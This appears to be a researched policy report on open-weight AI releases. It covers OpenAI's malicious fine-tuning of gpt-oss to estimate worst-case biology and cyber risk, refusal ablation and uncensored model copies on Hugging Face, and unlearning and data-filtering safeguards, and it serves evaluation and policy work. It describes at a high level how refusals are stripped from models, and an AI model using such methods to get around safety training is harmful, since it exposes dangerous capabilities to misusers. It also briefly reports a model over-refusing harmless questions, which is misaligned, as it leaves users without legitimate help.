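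The announcement does not explain whether Version 1.2 is acceptable without monitoring, which is the most important safety question. In April, Meta relied partly on monitoring to make the original Muse Spark acceptable, and nobody can monitor a private copy. Version 1.2 may have been rated differently, or the extra training may have made its dangerous abilities harder to recover. If that training mainly taught the model to refuse more often, its safety depends on whether the refusals survive further training by an attacker. Meta's framework requires it to consider such an attacker, but the announcement does not describe how the model performed against one.

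### Alibaba's releases

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 as a family of eight open-weight models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use. In its May technical report, Alibaba compared the models' scores in mathematics, coding, reasoning and many languages, but reported no tests of whether they could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba may have run tests it did not publish.

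In September 2025 Alibaba added Qwen3Guard, a set of downloadable classifiers that flag unsafe requests and answers. Like DeepSeek's filter, they work only if whoever runs the model installs them.

That month Alibaba also introduced Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, and offered it only through its own services. In February 2026 it published the weights of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model but kept Qwen3-Max closed. Alibaba did not attribute the different treatment to any dangerous-capability result. It was already withholding the weights of its largest model when Meta, which had the written gate, had not yet launched a closed flagship.

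Alibaba's release choices affect many users. In September 2025 the company counted more than 600 million downloads of its open models and 170,000 derivatives built by others. The *State of AI Report 2025*, from the investment firm Air Street Capital, put Qwen's share of each month's new language-model derivatives on Hugging Face at over 40%, while Llama's had fallen from about half in late 2024 to 15%. Downloads are a rough measure because one automated system can fetch the same file many times, but the derivatives show how many people were building on Qwen. Any dangerous ability in a Qwen model would therefore spread further than the same ability in a less popular one.

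### Test results or business reasons?

Commercial incentives are enough to explain why Alibaba releases some models openly and keeps its strongest one closed. Free models attract developers who may later rent servers from its cloud business, and the closed model gives some of them a reason to pay. A safety policy could lead to the same choice, since the strongest model is usually also the most dangerous, but without published test results there is no evidence that one did.

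Meta's motives are harder to separate. The high-risk rating is good evidence that testing influenced the decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April. Yet Meta was reportedly already planning to release closed versions first and open ones later, for competitive as well as safety reasons. Zuckerberg's change of tone also came about nine months before the launch. The test results may have led Meta to keep the model closed, or they may have supported a decision Meta would have made anyway.

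Commercial and political reasons are more prominent in Meta's return to open weights. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support. Zuckerberg presented American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Llama had given Meta influence over other developers' work, even while competitors made more money from closed models. Opening version 1.2 after launching Muse Wonder let Meta pursue that influence again without giving away its best product. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* covers an interview in which he said that not everything Meta does is open source.

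Meta plans to let its independent board approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In the essay that accompanied the August releases, however, Zuckerberg warned that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's lead. A board that takes its power seriously will sometimes have to impose such a delay.

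## gpt-oss: testing a model as an attacker might alter it

OpenAI had already trained an open-weight model the way an adversary might before deciding whether to publish it, as Meta's 2026 framework promises to do. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger one has 117 billion parameters, fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip and comes close to OpenAI's closed o4-mini on several benchmarks, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Before the release, OpenAI staff spent weeks trying to make the larger model as useful as they could for biological and cyber attacks.

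Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published the same day. They call their method malicious fine-tuning. The developer retrains its own model for harm, as an attacker might, and runs the dangerous-capability tests on the result.

### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. The gpt-oss models did well by that measure. When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on the larger model, between 98% and 99% of its answers were acceptable.

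One biology test shows how little an unaltered model's score reveals about the risk of a downloadable model. The test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The unaltered gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals, but before it added any biological training, the model scored 62.5%. OpenAI's rough estimate for human experts is 20%. A gate based on the first score would have passed a model that had the relevant knowledge but refused to share it.

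Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary tests, which send prompts and read the answers, can establish only a minimum for what a model could do in the worst case, while simulated tampering gives a better estimate of the maximum. They also say it makes sense to simulate an expert attacker even when the worry is about novices, because once a skilled team has uploaded an altered copy, a novice only needs to download it.

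### How OpenAI altered the model

Zhang complains that developers' release tests often describe the imagined attacker vaguely. Wallace and colleagues were fairly specific. Their attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and can collect specialist data. This attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can retrain one extensively. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

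They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it separately for each field. For biology, they gave it a web browser during training and used specialist datasets. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team made extra training material by having o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

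The researchers compared the results with those of o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests, and jailbroke the open-weight models to get answers.

### The biology results

The table shows scores in per cent on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The tacit-knowledge test is multiple choice and covers things people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, does the same with unpublished procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work. Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 could browse the web, but the other open-weight models could not.

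| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, unaltered | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, full biological training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
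| o3, refusals removed | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss nearly matched o3 on the first two tests and fell well behind on the two about laboratory procedures. (The study's text puts it one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but the plotted scores put it 1.2 points behind, the figure Zhang also gives.) The training aimed at its weakest skill achieved little, as the fine-tuned model scored less than two points above the unaltered model on ProtocolQA and less than three points above it on TroubleshootingBench.

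SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, covering pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. In its summary of all this work, OpenAI still rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth. The tests were complete before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so they included neither model.

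### The cyber results

Malicious fine-tuning barely helped with cyberattacks. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the altered model scored about three points below o3 and slightly above the original model, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model completed any of them unaided.

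Wallace and colleagues looked into why. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access made little difference because the model didn't use its browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from errors that had little to do with security, such as misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early.

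An attacker can also try again after failing. To estimate how much repeated attempts would help, the researchers fitted a curve in which the share of challenges solved after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α). Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failure. The curve implied that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. That many might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network.

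This is reassuring about gpt-oss but much less so about its successors. Poor time management and clumsy tool use are general weaknesses that developers of all AI agents are working to fix, so a later open-weight model could be much better at cyberattacks without anyone training it for them.

### The two parts of the release decision

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the High threshold of its Preparedness Framework, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that on most tests, some existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and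 that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Much of the argument that gpt-oss fell short of this relied on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, and fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. However, o3 was not far below High. OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. In a review of the study, METR (2025) pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA.

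The finding about gpt-oss therefore depends heavily on the two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. One outside reviewer advised OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, reasoning that no other test gave the same signal. That was the cautious choice for measurement, but it means a better way of teaching models to debug procedures could overturn the finding.

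### A baseline that moved during the study

At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. When Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking partway through, OpenAI added them. On the tacit-knowledge test, fine-tuned gpt-oss led R1-0528 by 7.0 points but Kimi K2 by only 1.1, so releasing the same model now looked like a much smaller step on this test.

R1-0528 was already ahead of gpt-oss on the long-form threat questions before the two new models arrived, and neither of them reduced gpt-oss's lead in troubleshooting, which stayed at 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI's conclusion that no single open-weight model was consistently the best is fair, but the results for the same weights would have been less reassuring in a comparison made a few weeks earlier.

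OpenAI tested its model thoroughly, but the baseline for judging the results also came partly from models that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released without publishing such tests. Developers without a gate therefore helped set the standard for OpenAI's.

Once gpt-oss was public, it became part of the baseline for later releases. If each new open-weight model beat the previous best on TroubleshootingBench by 7.3 points, the lead of fine-tuned gpt-oss over R1-0528, scores would rise from R1-0528's 18.4% to 25.7%, 33.0% and then 40.3%. Each step would be the same size as the first, which OpenAI accepted alongside near-parity on other tests, but the third model would exceed the 36.4% that OpenAI uses as its expert threshold.

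Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach High "even without any clear step change improvements". They propose considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, and the High threshold is meant to measure absolute risk. A fixed threshold would stop the third model in the example, whatever anyone else had published. But developers must share that threshold, or outsiders must at least be able to see it, and it will never stop a company that asks only whether its model goes much beyond existing ones. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

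### Was the comparison fair?

OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concede that they therefore underestimated these models' worst-case capabilities. For the decision about gpt-oss, this mostly errs on the side of caution, since equal treatment would probably have raised the other models' scores and made gpt-oss look less exceptional. But it could lead readers to underestimate the overall danger from open-weight models, because the existing ones may have been more capable than the table suggests.

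Test scores also don't reflect how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, which Wallace and colleagues list among the things they did not measure. The full R1, for example, is much harder to run than gpt-oss. Two models with equal scores can add different amounts of risk if many more people can retrain one of them.

### OpenAI as judge of its own release

OpenAI designed the tests, trained the model, set the threshold and made the decision, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. But it invited criticism from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who works on AI and cybersecurity. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent. Some of the recommendations it adopted changed the evidence. OpenAI added training data on debugging procedures, and it built TroubleshootingBench partly because material from the older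 test might have leaked into the models' training.

METR's account of the process, published in October 2025, shows how narrow the review was. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and no one asked it to consider an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

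METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or its reasoning. This is a serious gap because fixed thresholds are the part of the test meant to stop a series of small steps. Readers of the study can see that gpt-oss fell below several expert baselines, but not how far it was from the score that would have blocked its release.

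OpenAI also applied the same High threshold as it does to closed models. If Tse and colleagues are right that open-weight developers need a wider margin of safety, a fine-tuned model that performed about as well as o3 deserved more caution than o3, because OpenAI could have withdrawn o3.

### Could someone extract more?

The study estimates the worst case, and its authors list several ways they may have fallen short of it. Their datasets were small. The cyber training contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used fairly simple software around the model, although other researchers had obtained better results by dividing an attack among several cooperating agents. They also did not try restoring the hazardous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their only evidence on this last point is indirect. The model o4-mini, whose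 training data had not been filtered in the same way, did about as well on the biology tests once its refusals were gone.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. Malicious fine-tuning only partly addresses this limitation. A failed attack by a capable, well-funded team is much better evidence of safety than a refusal rate, but it covers only the methods that team tried in the time it had.

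*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes a newer attack that collects harmless-looking chemistry answers from a closed frontier model and trains an open-weight model on them. This training improved the performance of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmful tasks, even though the researchers had removed dangerous chemicals from the data. They did not test gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had used o3 in a similar supporting role in biology. In cybersecurity, they had trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and seen no improvement, so the approach does not work everywhere. Where it does work, an open-weight model could become more dangerous after its release because a better closed model has become available to generate training data. OpenAI's test would then need repeating, but OpenAI could no longer act on a worse result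 because the weights would already be public.

Repeating the study exactly is difficult for outsiders because OpenAI kept the maliciously fine-tuned weights private, and some of the datasets and the training system are proprietary. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* passed peer review for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, but peer review checks a paper's reasoning and presentation without rerunning its experiments. Anyone with enough computing power can still attempt their own version of the study on the public weights.

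Other developers have endorsed this kind of test more readily than they have published results from one. Neither DeepSeek's expanded report on R1, published six weeks after the gpt-oss study, nor Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open included such results. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release.

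## Uncensored copies of open-weight models on model hubs

OpenAI kept its altered versions of gpt-oss private, but other people publish open-weight models that they have altered to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading language models, hosts thousands of these uncensored versions, mostly uploaded by individuals and small teams. Anyone who wants a model without refusals can therefore usually download one instead of making it.

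### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model gains most of its knowledge early in training, from text on many subjects, including chemistry, biology and computer security. Safety training, which comes later, teaches the model to refuse certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training had removed dangerous knowledge from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are a proxy for knowledge that would help an attacker, but are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' scores, so safety training had not removed the knowledge.

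Refusal also depends on a small part of a model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that prompts the model will refuse differ from harmless ones along roughly one direction in that space. Suppressing activity along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing.

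Refusal ablation, often called abliteration, makes the change permanent by editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce the signal. It requires no further training, so it takes less compute than the older method of fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance. People also uncensor a model by merging it with one that is already uncensored. A model can refuse very consistently and still depend on this one signal, so a low rate of unsafe answers is no evidence that its refusals would be hard to remove.

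### Counting the copies

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" in the names, tags and descriptions of models. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, from 1,303 accounts. People and automated systems had downloaded them at least 43.1 million times. About half were based on Llama. Qwen's share rose from 16.6% of the repositories created before March 2025 to 32.1% of those created afterwards.

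The download figure is modest for a model hub, where a single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the figure probably counts some models that were not built to answer dangerous requests.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates models that somebody uncensored from repackaged copies. The company searched by keyword in several languages, went through the uploads of 15 known producers, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models from January 2024 to early March 2026. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

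Other counts use different methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from a small set of known uncensored models and trained a system to find more through connections between models. Two news reports give more recent totals: Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

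| Source | Date | Number on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | August 2025 (publication) | More than 11,000 uncensored models |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | 8,608 repositories matching safety-related keywords |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | More than 6,000 refusal-ablated models, up from about 600 in 2024 |
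| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 models with tags for removed safeguards |

These figures come from different counting methods, so the lower totals from mid-2026 don't mean the number of uncensored models fell. The two news reports counted models listed or tagged in particular ways, while 10a Labs also looked for models without an obvious label.

The trend is clearer in 10a Labs' own data. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until late 2025, when a free program that automated refusal ablation appeared. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and more than half of the new models were made with that program. Before then, refusal ablation required some understanding of how language models work internally. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that it had been a job for a senior data scientist at a leading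 laboratory.

The copies can also appear soon after the original. Sokhansanj found that jumps in the number of uncensored models tended to follow major open-weight releases. For example, Z.AI released the near-frontier model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and on August 31 an American start-up launched a version without many of its safeguards, as reported in Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

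However, GLM-5.3 is not typical of the models people uncensor. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries were models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, which run on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer. Sokhansanj found that the most common size was about 8 billion, a small fraction of R1's size. Most uncensored derivatives are therefore copies of models well behind the frontier, and a count of thousands is better evidence of how routine the practice has become than of how much dangerous ability is in circulation.

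### What the models do once the refusals are gone

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts, which covered subjects such as fraud, disinformation and criminal instructions. Most of the prompts were plain requests without a jailbreak attempt. Counting partial answers, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades agreed almost perfectly with a human's on a sample of 300 answers. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier version of the paper. Model size made no consistent difference. Some copies with 14 billion parameters complied as often as copies several times larger.

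The 80% average also means that the "uncensored" label is only partly accurate. Some of the models still refused a fair number of requests, and results varied with the skill and method of whoever had altered them. The most compliant model in the test was a merge of several others.

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, tried to measure what models knew as well as how often they complied. They wrote a program to generate 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and recorded how often each model complied. They then multiplied the compliance rate by the model's accuracy on the harmless multiple-choice questions:

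effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The "safety gap" is the difference between this product of accuracy and compliance rate with the safeguards removed and with them intact. On the biology questions, most of the original Llama models complied less than 5% of the time, and the stripped versions complied up to 95% of the time. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. If every original complied 5% of the time and every stripped copy 95%, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The real compliance rates varied, but the gap grew with size in both the Llama and Qwen families.

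The product is a rough proxy. Random guessing would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so even a model with no relevant knowledge would show a sizeable gap once it stopped refusing. Recognising a correct answer about microbiology is also much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, where the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method would overestimate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The direction of the result is easier to trust than its size, because if safety training hides knowledge without removing it, ending the refusals would expose more in a more knowledgeable model.

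An attacker would keep most of this advantage if removing refusals left the model's other abilities intact. In the same study, refusal ablation barely changed the quality ratings of answers to harmless trivia questions, whereas fine-tuning lowered them by 10 to 30 percentage points. A forum post, *What does abliteration actually cost*, tested a refusal-ablated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that had been downloaded about 216,000 times.

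| Test | Original | Refusal-ablated copy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge and reasoning) | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| TruthfulQA, single-answer version (resisting common misconceptions) | 40.3% | 34.5% |

The first difference is small enough to be noise. The second suggests that the edit also changed how readily the model contradicts a popular belief, though one copy of one model isn't enough to establish why.

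There is less evidence about the largest models. Dombrowski and colleagues could not run refusal ablation on the 405-billion-parameter Llama with their hardware, so their finding about quality only covers models up to around 70 billion parameters. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that at frontier scale the process is uncertain and can measurably degrade a model. The start-up that altered GLM-5.3 advertises that the model's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged", but it has a product to sell. For now, the claim that removing refusals barely reduces a model's quality is well supported for models that run on one good computer and less so for near-frontier ones.

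### How one skilled person supplies everyone else

Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups by what they can do to a model. Ordinary users only run what they find, while skilled developers can edit or fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully, and the fourth group has resources comparable to the original developer's. A public release reaches all four groups, so ordinary users can run whatever the more capable groups upload.

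10a Labs' census shows this division of labour. At least 1,055 accounts produced uncensored models and at least 1,011 repackaged them, and only 24% of the first group also belonged to the second. Repackagers store a model's parameters at lower numerical precision so that the file fits on consumer hardware, and they use formats that popular programs can open directly. Each original had an average of 2.4 such copies. Users can ask some repackagers to convert a model that is too large or awkward to run.

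Companies also commission and sell uncensored models. One commercial AI service paid a well-known hobbyist to produce an uncensored version of a model from the French developer Mistral, and others then published 73 repackaged copies. The start-up behind the altered GLM-5.3 sells access to the model, which few individuals could run themselves. Its customers don't need the skill to remove the refusals or the hardware that Tse and colleagues describe as a barrier at the frontier.

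The effort required to remove safeguards is therefore a poor measure of protection. Even if removing them took an expert a month, the expert would have to do it only once for each model.

### What hubs restrict, and what happens to removed copies

A hub can still decide what it will host after weights become public. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), which records the rules as of May 2026, quotes a ban on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. According to ConductAtlas' summary, uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that others misuse their work. Another clause allows the company to moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances.

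Such rules are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. An uncensored chatbot will write malicious code on request, but it will also do ordinary work such as summarising a contract. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other uncensored models stayed up, and questioned how the company was following its own policy. Removing models because of their marketing is workable, but an uploader can avoid removal by describing an equally capable model more blandly. Stokel-Walker argues that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has made the question more pressing.

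Hubs also let uploaders require users to log in and request access before downloading a model. This could suit an uncensored model made for research. It works badly for the original model because, as Sokhansanj points out, a third party who re-hosts it need not keep the requirement. A user who doesn't want a record of the download can take the copy instead. Tse and colleagues report that derivatives don't reliably preserve the original developer's restrictions on use, and Toh and Jain add that each time somebody modifies and re-uploads a model, it gets harder to establish who is responsible for it.

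Removal has a limited effect for the same reason. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the second-largest repackager in the census, an account with 936 compressed uncensored models, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them, but it found that copies of the models persisted elsewhere. The account had repackaged other people's work, so its disappearance didn't affect the originals.

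Users who have warning of a ban can move models to another hub, as happened with image models. Civitai, a hub for image generators, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to depict real people, many of which people had used to create pornography without the subjects' consent. Users organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found them. The developer of a program that automatically removes refusals from models told NPR that he was already working to keep the program available in case platforms took down refusal-ablated models.

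Hubs have some leverage because distribution is concentrated. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' census, and Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts accounted for 85.8% of tracked downloads. Action against a few large accounts would make uncensored models harder to find and less convenient to run, which might deter casual users. It would not stop anyone who already had a copy, and the free programs for making new ones would still work.

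### Legitimate uses

Hubs have reason to hesitate before banning these models outright. Researchers need models that don't refuse requests so they can find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and FAR.AI did with its toolkit. Security testers have permission to attack the systems they test, but an ordinary model may decline to help because their request looks the same as a criminal's. Michigan Public quotes Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, as saying that police can use an altered model to simulate how a terrorist might plan an attack.

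Some users find refusals excessive. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it rejected harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, and Gizmodo suggests that the start-up was targeting developers with such complaints. The start-up's model still refuses to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The developer who spoke to NPR objected on political grounds, resenting that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues raised a similar concern about concentrated power when arguing for open weights.

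Public software projects give a rough idea of how people use uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 that used or recommended one. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37%. Public code is an imperfect sample because careful criminals have no reason to publish theirs, and it does not show whether anyone used a project to commit a crime. Still, a ban on uncensored models would affect many people besides attackers.

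A hub can require users to request access to an uncensored model, but it cannot stop an approved user from passing the file on. If it could, access requests would be a reasonable compromise, since a security company could identify itself and explain its purpose, as it would to a closed developer offering restricted access.

### What a refusal rate measures after release

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover only what prompting can achieve. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed.

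The lower bound can be far below the true value, and it can also hide differences between models. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the effective dangerous capability of the original models stayed roughly constant as they got larger, because refusals kept it close to zero. When the researchers removed the safeguards, it rose with size. A developer testing only the original versions would have seen no reason to treat the largest Llama more carefully than the smallest.

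A model's high refusal rate does not reliably carry over to its derivatives. In Sokhansanj's test, the unmodified Qwen models complied with fewer unsafe prompts than the unmodified Llama, yet several copies based on Qwen were among the most compliant models tested. The comparison included only five unmodified models, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it does show that a ranking of developers by their original models' refusal rates would not hold for the copies in circulation.

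Refusals still matter for people who use the released version unmodified, and most users never look for an uncensored copy. Refusals can keep a teenager from getting instructions for self-harm, or a company's chatbot from embarrassing the company. But an evaluation gate for severe misuse is meant to address a much smaller group, who have good reason to look for an uncensored copy. When assessing that risk, a developer deciding whether to publish weights should rely little on the refusal rate unless the model's safeguards survive modification.

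## Attempts to build safeguards that survive release

Removing a model's refusals exposes only what the model already knows, so several research groups have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, either by removing it from a finished model or by preventing the model from learning it. If this worked reliably, a developer whose model showed a dangerous capability in testing could remake it without that capability and publish the weights, with no need to control who downloads them.

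### Taking knowledge out after training

Unlearning methods train a finished model further to remove its knowledge of one subject while preserving the rest. Tamper-resistant training tries to make removing a model's safeguards closer in difficulty to retraining the whole model. Both take much less compute than training a new model from scratch.

Neither has held up well. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, concluded from earlier studies that attackers could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often far fewer. (A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text.)

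Some of these methods had looked stronger in their developers' own tests. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which small changes to the attacker's training settings defeated supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards. Earlier attacks were also shorter than those O'Brien and colleagues later ran. A model that has lost its knowledge of pathogens gets the same low score on a quiz as one that has merely learned not to use it, and only a serious attempt to restore the knowledge reveals the difference.

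### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons by filtering its training data. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents had fewer than two and passed the filter without further checks.

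The researchers made two filtered versions of the data. For the stricter one, they discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. For the weaker one, they did the same in the main stage of training, but in the short final stage they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

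O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used the biology part of the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. Always picking the longest answer on this test scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which they never showed the model the options together and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

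On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. On the first, they showed less dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model but slightly more than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Before anyone attacked the models, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking.

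The filtered models' advantage appeared under fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which a company might do for harmless reasons, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

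O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But, as they acknowledge, a filter that discards one document in twelve may remove useful material that these tests don't cover. The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original biology test. A small, unnoticed loss in such a model could matter to a scientist using a much better one.

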